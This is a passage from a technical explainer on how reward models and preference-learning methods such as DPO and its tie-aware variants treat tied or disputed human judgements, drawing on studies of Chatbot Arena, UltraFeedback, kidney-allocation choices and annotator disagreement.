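| Conflicting considerations | Tie or can't tell | Equally good | Negligibly better / unsure | Tie |
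| Both unacceptable | Tie | Equally good | Any grade, plus "both unsafe" in safety data | Both are bad |
| Not enough knowledge | Can't tell | Equally good | Negligibly better / unsure | Tie |

### How common ties are

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted ties in several popular datasets. In a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations, 29.4% of the votes were ties. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, 17.0% of pairs had identical scores. The figure was 12.1% in a version that keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt.

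The UltraFeedback pairs were tied because their scores matched, although nobody had judged the answers equal. Each score is a weighted combination of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so a more helpful answer and a more truthful one could get the same total and appear in the data as a tie. Human ratings can also produce such ties. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset (2024) rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, so two answers can share a rating even though no annotator judged them equally good.

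### What draws in Chatbot Arena track

Rating systems for chatbots usually treat a draw as chess ratings do. They take it as evidence that the two chatbots are about equally strong and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, about 160,000 in all, of which 30–40% were draws. Four rating systems processed the votes in chronological order, predicting whether each would be a win, a loss or a draw before using it to update the ratings. The researchers repeated the test with the ratings left unchanged after every draw.

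Ignoring draws when updating ratings raised accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The absolute gains were small. For example, accuracy on votes about web-search chatbots rose from 46.3% to 47.3% with Bradley-Terry ratings. Ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes.

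The closeness of two chatbots' ratings barely predicted whether they would draw. Draws were slightly less common only among the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences. The question mattered more. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions that scored 0 for difficulty, and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. Other scores made no clear difference, except that the most subjective questions led to fewer draws.

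These results concern the strength of chatbots, but chatbots of unequal strength can give equally good answers. Guo and colleagues describe a user who asked for the height of Mount Everest. One chatbot gave the figure in a single sentence, the other gave it in a paragraph about the mountain, and the user voted for a tie. The tie is weak evidence about which chatbot is stronger, but the answers may have been equally good for someone who wanted a number. Reward models score answers rather than chatbots, so the study does not show that they should ignore ties.

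The study also gives little support to the idea that many ties reflect conflicting considerations. Such conflicts should be most common for subjective questions, like the one about the care home, yet the most subjective questions produced the fewest ties. Perhaps people who ask such questions know what kind of answer they want. Most Chatbot Arena ties probably resemble the Everest example more than the choice between F and W. This evidence is indirect because a language model rated the questions and nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

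### People who decline to choose between patients

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, a decision in which conflict is more likely. Participants knew only each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In the first study, 62 people could choose a patient or flip a coin, while 60 others answered the same 15 questions but had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 responses, or 30%.

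If people choose a coin flip because they are indifferent, those who would have flipped a coin should split evenly between the patients when they have to choose. The researchers compared the votes for the more popular patient in each question.

| How the votes were counted | Share for the more popular patient |
| --- | --- |
| Coin allowed, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, half a vote to each patient | 77% |
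| No coin allowed | 83% |

With either way of counting coin flips, the results differed significantly from the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have flipped a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. Many of them evidently leaned toward one patient but preferred not to decide.

McElfresh and colleagues asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. In one comparison, the patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. They had noticed the difference, but perhaps didn't think one drink should decide who gets a kidney. An annotator might likewise notice that one answer is a sentence shorter and consider this irrelevant. If the form requires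 a winner and she picks the shorter answer, the dataset will record a preference for brevity that she would not endorse.

In the second study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients and could again flip a coin. The researchers fitted several formulas for indecision to the responses of each of the 106 people who flipped at least once. A formula in which people flip when the patients' values are close fitted best for 29 people, and one in which they flip when they value both patients highly fitted best for 22. Flipping when the values differ greatly was the best fit for 11 people, and flipping when both patients have low value was the best fit for 8. A general-purpose neural network did best for 30 people, and simple baselines did best for the other 6.

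The formula for conflicting considerations, in which a person flips a coin unless one patient is better on every feature by some margin, was not the best fit for anyone. This counts against conflict as the main reason for the coin flips, but the test was narrow. The formula is a strict version of the idea, and the other indecision formulas assume that each person has a single underlying value for each patient. The fits were also close. On new questions, the small-difference formula typically gave people's actual responses a probability of about 0.43, compared with 0.41 for a standard model without a special rule for indecision.

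People may also flip a coin because it seems fairer to the patients or because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Those motives matter less when annotators are comparing chatbot answers, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to how often they would decline to rank F and W.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of choice, and the models flipped the coin far less often than people did. They then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. These models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. An AI judge trained to produce ties at the human rate could therefore still put them on the wrong pairs.

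Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with more specific labels: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or more information is needed. They tried these labels only on language models, which still rarely declined to choose. Similar labels could distinguish several reasons for a tie between chatbot answers, but none of the four would let an annotator record that F and W are each better in a different way.

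## What reward models do with ties

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a tied pair doesn't fit it. Developers can leave such pairs out, pick a winner anyway, give each answer half a win, or switch to a model that allows ties. To compare these options, suppose annotators now judge all six pairs of the care-home answers. They choose F+ over F and W+ over W, as before, and mark all four pairings of a frank answer with a warm one as ties.

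### Dropping tied pairs

Many developers leave the ties out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2, two families of open language models, as examples. According to the passage it quotes from the Llama 3 report, Meta kept pairs for DPO in which the chosen answer was rated "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. This rule removes weak preferences as well as ties.

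The Qwen2 report describes how Alibaba's developers sampled several answers to a prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on that pair. This kept close pairs out of the data without discarding any tie labels, since nobody had compared the answers.

In the care-home case, dropping the four ties leaves only the two original verdicts, which are consistent with six different orders. The ties were the only evidence of how frank answers compare with warm ones, so without them the model's ranking of those pairs depends on its features and starting point.

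Chen and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on clear verdicts gives tied answers similar scores, using a model that translates Chinese into English. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and rated them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. The highest-rated and lowest-rated translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest ratings formed a tied pair. They trained the model with DPO on about 16,000 clear pairs, then measured the gaps between its scores on new pairs made in the same way.

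The gap averaged 8.2 in favour of the better translation on clear pairs (standard deviation 12.0) and 0.7 on tied pairs (standard deviation 13.2). The gaps on tied pairs were therefore about as large, but could favour either translation. The trained model gave one translation a winning probability close to 1 in most tied pairs. These ties came from a metric, not from people, but the results show that leaving ties out of training doesn't make a model neutral about them.

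### Picking a winner anyway

A developer can also keep a tied pair and label one answer as the winner, sometimes without meaning to. Guo and colleagues give an example from the version of UltraFeedback with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Both answers to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession said that she was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5. The answer listed as chosen also states a confidence of 95%, so training on this pair rewards that statement, although the ratings gave no reason to. If the reward model starts by scoring the two answers equally, training pushes on each score with a strength of 0.5, just as it would if GPT-4 had rated one answer higher.

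Choosing the winner at random avoids favouring any feature systematically. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse forms that require a winner, and assume that annotators who see a tie pick either answer with equal probability. Over many judgements, an answer's share of wins is then

chance of a real win + ½ × chance of a tie.

On average, picking the winner of a tie at random has the same effect as counting the tie as half a win for each answer. Random picks add noise, though, because each row still trains the model to score one answer above the other.

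The kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues suggested that people who are forced to choose may not pick at random. Their choices can contain a weak preference that would be lost if they did. The developer has to decide whether the data should include a preference that people would rather not express.

### Half a win each

Splitting the win directly removes the noise. The loss for a tied pair becomes

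−½ log σ(gap) − ½ log σ(−gap),

which is smallest when the gap is zero. Christiano and colleagues used this method for clips that people had marked as equal, and Nakano and colleagues used it for WebGPT.

For the care-home answers, the best fit is easy to work out by hand. Each answer takes part in three comparisons. F+ and W+ each have one win and two half-wins, which makes 2. F and W each have one loss and two half-wins, which makes 1. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, at the best-fitting scores, each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. F+ and W+ have the same record, so they get the same score, and so do F and W. Write g for the gap between the two levels. F+ should beat F and W with probability σ(g) each, and W+ with probability 0.5, so

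2σ(g) + 0.5 = 2.

This gives σ(g) = 0.75 and g = ln 3, or about 1.10.

The solution is unique because a half-win counts as a win in each direction, which satisfies Ford's condition. Giving F+ and W+ the same score also seems reasonable. But the model gives F+ a 75% chance of beating W, although the annotators couldn't decide between them, and only a 75% chance of beating F, although everyone preferred F+. F and W have the same score, so F+ must have the same chance against both, and the fit averages its 100% share of wins against F and its 50% share against W.

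Collecting a hundred times as many judgements of every pair would not change this result, but collecting more judgements of only the tied pairs would make it worse. If annotators judged each frank-warm pair nine times for every judgement of F+ against F or W+ against W, the predicted chance of F+ beating F would fall to (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, which is close to the 50% for a tie even though everyone endorsed the correction.

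### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties long before anyone trained a reward model. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published one extension in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Chen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind both.

Rao and Kupper started from a judge whose perception isn't perfectly sharp. She perceives the true gap between two items plus some random noise, which follows the logistic distribution. In the Bradley-Terry model she picks a winner according to whether the perceived difference is above or below zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α, and she declares a tie unless the perceived difference is larger than α in one direction or the other. The probability that gap + noise exceeds α is σ(gap − α), so

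- P(a beats b) = σ(gap − α)
- P(b beats a) = σ(−gap − α)
- P(tie) = 1 − σ(gap − α) − σ(−gap − α).

If ν = e^α, two equal answers each win with probability 1 / (1 + ν) and tie with probability (ν − 1) / (ν + 1). At ν = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. At ν = 3, equal answers tie half the time.

Davidson used no threshold and instead imposed two requirements. First, the odds between the two possible winners should be the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, so that P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) = e^gap. Second, the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Write p for P(b beats a) and 2ν for the constant of proportionality. The three outcomes then have probabilities p × e^gap, p and 2νp × e^(gap/2), and they must add up to one. Therefore

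- P(a beats b) = e^gap / (1 + e^gap + 2ν e^(gap/2))
- P(tie) = 2ν e^(gap/2) / (1 + e^gap + 2ν e^(gap/2)).

Two equal answers tie with probability ν / (1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1.

Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 for the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 for the Davidson model, so that answers with equal scores tie half the time in both. The table uses the same values to give the chances that the higher-scoring answer wins, ties or loses.

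| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / lose | Davidson: win / tie / lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

In both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, ties are most likely between answers with equal scores and become rare as the gap between the scores grows, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. For a tied pair with a gap of 2, the pull on each score is 0.67 under Rao-Kupper, 0.38 if the tie is counted as half a win for each answer, and 0.23 under Davidson.

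In the Rao-Kupper model, annotators tie answers that seem nearly equal. Liu and colleagues prove that if annotators follow this model, counting each tie as half a win for each answer and fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives a smaller reward gap than the true one. With ν = 3 and a true gap of 2, the better answer wins 71% of the time and gets half of the 25% that are ties, for a total of 83%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.61. The learned gap is never more than log((1 + ν²) / 2ν) below the true one, or 0.51 here, and the order of the two answers doesn't change.

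Their proof treats each pair separately, which a real fit can't do. Suppose A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, so A leads C by 4. The three gaps shrink to 1.61, 1.61 and 3.51, but the first two add up to only 3.23, so no three scores can match all three gaps exactly, and the fit can only approximate them. With Davidson's model and ν = 1, this problem disappears because the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie is exactly σ(gap/2). Every gap is then halved, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty β in the formula for the best policy. So for near-equal answers, counting a tie as half a win each distorts the scores only mildly, and a developer can largely undo this by lowering β.

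### What a tie parameter cannot express

The care-home verdicts are a different matter, and no value of ν will fit them. The reason is that four of the score gaps are linked:

[r(F+) − r(W)] + [r(W+) − r(F)] = [r(F+) − r(F)] + [r(W+) − r(W)].

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four scores with the same signs. Suppose each corrected answer beats its uncorrected version at least 90% of the time. In both models, the chance of winning depends only on the gap and rises with it. If g is the gap at which that chance is exactly 90%, both gaps on the right are at least g, so their sum is at least 2g. The two gaps on the left have the same sum, so at least one of them is also at least g. So either F+ beats W or W+ beats F at least 90% of the time, and annotators can tie that pair at most 10% of the time, but in the example they tied both pairs every time.

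The argument works for any percentage, and for the Bradley-Terry model as well. Raising ν makes g larger but doesn't affect the sum.

When fitted to the six verdicts, both models again give F and W the same score, so F+ must have the same chances against each, although it beat F and tied with W. The best either model can do is give F+ a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of tying in each case. Both approach this as ν and the gap grow together, and the ties between F+ and W+ and between F and W become nearly certain. That improves on half-wins, which give F+ a 25% chance of losing to F. But the correction that everyone endorsed still comes out exactly as uncertain as the choice between F+ and W.

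Rao and Kupper's judge is a noisy version of an annotator who notices only differences above a threshold. That annotator couldn't give all six verdicts here. If she notices each correction, the two corrections add up to more than twice the threshold. F+'s lead over W and W+'s lead over F have the same sum, so she would notice at least one of them.

The six verdicts do fit if the developer gives frank-warm pairs a separate, very high threshold for ties, on the grounds that people compare different styles less precisely. But the score gap is then no longer enough to predict whether people will tie a pair, and the model has to learn a second quantity for each pair, as some models that can leave pairs unranked do. If the developer keeps only the score for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, the higher threshold doesn't affect which answer comes first.

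This matters less if most ties resemble the one between the two answers about the height of Mount Everest, because a single tie parameter then suits most of the data. To find out how common the other pattern is, a developer could take many pairs of different answers, add a corrected version of each answer, and collect all six comparisons among each set of four.

### Experiments with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training on the same translations: ordinary DPO on clear pairs, ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs (counting the slightly higher-rated translation as the winner of each tie), and DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model in place of Bradley-Terry. They ran similar experiments with French-to-English translation and with summaries of Reddit posts.

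Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. It also kept the trained model closer to its starting point, and theory predicts this. For the ideal DPO policy,

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β),

where γ is the share of people who prefer a to b. If γ is one half, the last factor is 1. A tie therefore tells DPO to leave the odds between the two answers as they were. If the starting model wrote W+ three times as often as F+, the trained model should too. Equal scores in this setting don't mean that the two answers become equally common.

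With either tie model, the added pairs no longer hurt performance. It was about the same as with clear pairs alone, but the trained models stayed closer to the starting model. The researchers also used the Rao-Kupper formulas to classify new pairs as clear or tied by their most probable outcome.

| Training (β = 0.1) | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
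| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, with ties given a winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| DPO with the Rao-Kupper model | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Even training on tied pairs with arbitrarily chosen winners greatly reduced the score gaps on those pairs, because the labels push scores in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel. The tie model reduced the gaps further. Some of the improvement on tied pairs came with lower accuracy on clear pairs, which the model trained only on clear pairs classified best.

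None of these ties came from people. In the summary experiment, people had picked a winner in every pair. The researchers trained a model on all the comparisons and, for each post, relabelled as a tie the pair whose summaries the model scored closest together. Those summaries could be close in quality, or the model could have failed to learn the difference people saw between them.

The version that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) published under the same title reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. Chen's slides for the paper explain how the researchers chose the tied pairs. For mathematics, they drew eight solutions to each school problem and, if all eight were correct, picked two at random as a tied pair. Those solutions are equally good for anyone who only wants the right answer. For translation, they called two versions tied when different metrics ranked them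 in opposite orders, which is closer to a conflict between considerations than to equality. The tie model treats both kinds of pair the same way and pulls the scores within each pair together. Better average results don't show that this was right for the translation pairs, because a developer can get better translations without knowing whether the tied ones were equally good.

Guo and colleagues also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO and called the result TODO. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both answers the same score. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers, the smaller model scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO when the data contained no ties. With 30% ties, the scores fell to 6.24 and 6.14. Part of the drop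 may come from having fewer clear pairs, since every dataset had the same size. For this model, the benefit came from the threshold, which makes training push harder on clear pairs, and not from the ties. The larger model did best with 20% ties.

A repeat of the test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where the ties are human judgements. DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 77.5% to 76.3% when 17% of the training pairs were ties. TODO's accuracy depended on the threshold.

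| Threshold α | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

At α = 1.2 training failed altogether. The largest gain is 1.7 points, and it disappears as the threshold rises. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, as it did for UltraFeedback, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so these results are compatible with a small benefit or none. The UltraFeedback test contained only pairs with a winner, so it couldn't measure whether the trained models gave tied answers similar scores.

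Liu and colleagues, who say they had no human-labelled ties, asked two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the two answers in each pair of HH-RLHF were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). People tied a far larger share of pairs in Chatbot Arena, though that is a different dataset. The two models' counts differ by a factor of four on the same pairs, which suggests that whether an AI judge calls a tie depends heavily on which model is judging.

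Ties were too rare to affect training on the full dataset, so Liu and colleagues built smaller datasets in which ties were common. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on each, once with ordinary DPO and once with the Rao-Kupper version. Either Llama or Qwen supplied the labels, and the other compared the trained models' answers. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose. With Llama's labels, it won more than half of the comparisons whenever the share was above 20%. With Qwen's labels it did slightly worse, perhaps because Qwen called too many pairs equal.

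They also tried to correct for shrunken gaps when the data has no tie labels, by assuming a value of ν and adjusting the gap in the loss. With ν = 5, the larger model's answers beat those from ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons judged by Llama and 54% of those judged by Qwen. These percentages exclude ties, where the judge named no winner.

Nearly all of these experiments used DPO. Guo and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model on wins and ties but leave this to future work. The DPO results may not apply to separate reward models, since the two kinds of model ranked paraphrases differently in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

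### Graded preferences

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" contain information about the size of a gap, which a bare choice doesn't. Meta's filter for Llama 3 used the grades only to decide which pairs to keep. For Llama 2, Meta had put them into the reward model's loss as a margin m, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(gap − m).

With a margin of m = 0, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. With m = 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, so training keeps pushing hard to widen it. The loss with a margin is the same as the Rao-Kupper loss for a win, with the margin in place of the threshold. ODPO, a version of DPO, sets its margin from the difference between the two answers' ratings. In a test by Guo and colleagues, ODPO was 76.8% accurate on UltraFeedback pairs with a winner and scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, compared with 76.4% and 5.94 for ordinary DPO.

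Guo and colleagues also propose extending ODPO to ties by using the rating difference as the threshold α. This fails in the simplest case, where tied answers have the same rating, because the threshold is then zero, the model gives ties a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. A developer would have to set a minimum threshold above zero.

A fuller approach adds thresholds to Rao and Kupper's model so that every grade has its own probability. Suppose the annotator reports a tie when the perceived difference is below 0.5, "slightly better" when it is between 0.5 and 2, and "much better" above that. If the true gap is 1, she calls the better answer much better 27% of the time and slightly better 35% of the time. She reports a tie 20% of the time, and calls the worse answer slightly better 13% of the time and much better 5% of the time. The spread of grades therefore helps determine the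 size of the gap.

Grades don't avoid the limit on ties. The chance that the annotator rates an answer at least slightly better still depends only on the reward gap and rises with it, so the same proof applies. If people reliably rate each corrected care-home answer slightly better than its original, the model must predict a reliable preference in at least one frank-warm pair. Treating Llama 2's grade "negligibly better / unsure" as a small margin also assumes that the annotators saw a small difference and weren't just unsure.

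### Testing answers that are equally right

Most tests of reward models contain only pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added a set of 102 questions, called Ties, that each have several correct answers. One question is to name a colour of the rainbow, and "red" and "green" are equally good answers. They wrote the questions by hand with help from AI models.

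The score for this part depends on both whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning should then push the language model more strongly towards correct answers than towards one correct answer over another.

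The best overall model in the 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.2 out of 100 on ties. Two judge models from Contextual AI scored just over 90, and a smaller Skywork model with 4 billion parameters scored 67.4. General ability doesn't guarantee a good score on ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored above 90 on safety and on staying on topic but only 67.2 on ties.

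A reward model can get a perfect score on the test without rating equally correct answers equally. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. It passes both checks, because "green" leads "brown" by 1.2 and "red" leads "green" by only 0.8. Yet best-of-n sampling would always choose "red" over "green", and the best policy with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by e^8, or about 3,000. The test limits the gap between correct answers only relative to their lead over wrong ones, and the remaining gap can still remove nearly all the variety that the test is meant to protect.

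Some later evaluations leave out ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests AI judges that follow written criteria, removes the ties section of RewardBench 2 because its evaluation uses one right answer and three wrong ones.

The rainbow questions also test only one kind of tie. "Red" and "green" should get equal scores because any correct colour fully answers the question, and nobody finds it hard to choose between them. A comparable test for F+ and W+ would need answers that people had declined to rank for other reasons, along with slightly improved versions of each. It would also need to count some result other than a small gap in scores as correct.

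## Disagreement between annotators treated as noise

A reward model can give two answers equal scores even when every annotator picks a winner. Suppose half of the annotators firmly prefer F+ and half W+. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared which answer the daughter got. An uneven split loses information too. If 60% choose F+ and 40% choose W+, the Bradley-Terry model represents the result as a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, regardless of who the 40% are or how strongly they feel.

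### One true score plus random error

The Bradley-Terry model correctly describes a group of annotators if every answer has one true score and the annotators differ only by chance. Each annotator then judges answers with random error, as in Rao and Kupper's model, but without the threshold for ties. The errors must be independent across annotators and answers, and all follow the same distribution. If that is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows the logistic distribution, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

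The exact distribution of the errors matters little for the ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited comparisons, training ranks answers by their average value to the population if the errors are independent and identically distributed across answers. The proof excludes some unusual distributions but covers normal and uniform errors. The errors can be lasting tastes as well as mistakes, as long as a person's taste for one answer is unrelated to her taste for another.

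A preference for warmth violates that condition. An annotator who values W+ more than average will probably also value W and most other warm answers more than average. Her departures from the average are then correlated, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### What a 60/40 split can hide

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which populations could produce the same anonymous choices. For example, three different populations would each choose F+ over W+ 60% of the time.

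| Population | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, reverses her choice | Would decline to choose if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone leans slightly towards F+ and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick F+ and 40% always pick W+ | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick F+ and 80% have no preference and pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

If each annotator judges the pair once and has to pick a winner, the data look the same in all three cases. More annotators would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

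Score a choice of F+ as +1, a choice of W+ as −1 and no preference as 0. Write μ for the population's average score, τ for the variance between different people's own averages, and α for the share of responses with no preference. Anonymous forced choices determine μ, since F+ wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of them, but Saravanan and colleagues prove that they are compatible with every α up to 1 − |μ| and every τ up to 1 − α − μ². If F+ wins 60% of the choices, μ is 0.2, and up to 80% of the responses could have been given without a preference. If none were, τ can be anything from 0, where each person picks F+ 60% of the time, to 0.96, where 60% of people always pick F+ and the rest always pick W+.

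Two changes to data collection would supply what is missing. If annotators can decline to choose, α is visible directly. If some of them judge the same pair twice, a simple identity gives τ:

disagreement between annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ/2.

For the two firm camps, this is 0.48 − 0 = 0.96/2. The identity assumes that only an annotator's lasting taste links her first and second judgements, so it would overstate τ if she remembered her first answer and repeated it.

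Saravanan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated pairs in which disagreement came mostly from noise, from a lasting split, or from many hidden ties. A rule that used only forced choices identified the kind of pair little better than guessing, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions identified all three reliably. But each simulated pair had 512 anonymous choices, whereas most pairs in a real dataset have one. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose, which the kidney study gave reasons to doubt. They point out that forced choices would be even harder to interpret without that assumption.

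The difference matters once a developer trains a language model on the scores. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, a score gap of 0.41 makes the best policy write F+ about 58 times as often as W+. Hardly anyone loses much if everyone leans slightly towards F+, but if the population consists of two firm camps, two people in five nearly always get the answer they would have rejected.

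### Divided pairs in real datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often annotators disagree and why. They used and released the individual judgements from two datasets that had been public only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer on a five-point scale. The researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that annotator's preference.

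A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten types in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

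| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
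| Refusals | Whether the chatbot is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not from annotators' errors. The table is stronger evidence that errors aren't the main cause than that individual preferences are. Errors played a part in at most a quarter of the divided pairs, but an annotator who preferred the longer answer one day might have preferred the shorter one on another. The annotators of each pair were different people and gave one judgement each, so the result of Saravanan and colleagues implies that their choices can't show whether a preference was lasting or temporary. Identifying the causes also depends partly on interpretation.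 When three of the researchers labelled the same pairs independently, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most had called a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on strongly divided pairs. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favour one answer in a strongly divided pair almost as much as it favours an answer that everyone prefers.

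Small score gaps don't help identify disputed pairs either. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gives a smaller gap to a random pair that strongly divided annotators than to a random pair that didn't. Guessing would score 50%, and their Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. Training on every annotator's label rather than only the majority label made little difference.

That is surprising for the models trained on every label, because training on a pair that splits annotators two against two pushes its score gap towards zero. One possible reason is that divided pairs tend to contain answers that differ in obvious ways, such as length and formatting. Whatever weights the model has learned for those features would then produce a large gap in one direction or the other. An AI judge did no better, naming a winner in 74% of divided MultiPref pairs and in 73% of those where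 annotators agreed.

### How training adds up people's preferences

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained on their comparisons has to combine their rankings into one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training does this by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. The result holds for data with "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion she applied.

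Suppose there is a third answer, X, which offers the daughter sympathy and the number of a carers' helpline but no advice. Most people find it useless, but some would rather she read anything kind than a blunt recommendation. From best to worst,

- 60% of people rank the answers F+, W+, X
- 40% of people rank them W+, X, F+.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the win rates are as follows.

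| Answer | Against F+ | Against W+ | Against X | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W+ | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| F+ | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| X | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

W+ has the highest average, so the reward model ranks it first, although 60% of people prefer F+ to W+. As in the example with half-wins, each answer's expected number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number. When all answers face the same opponents equally often, a higher score means more expected wins, so the scores must follow the same order as the win totals. Solving the equations puts W+'s score 0.31 above F+'s and F+'s score 1.24 above X's. The model therefore gives W+ a 58% chance of beating F+, when the true figure is 40%.

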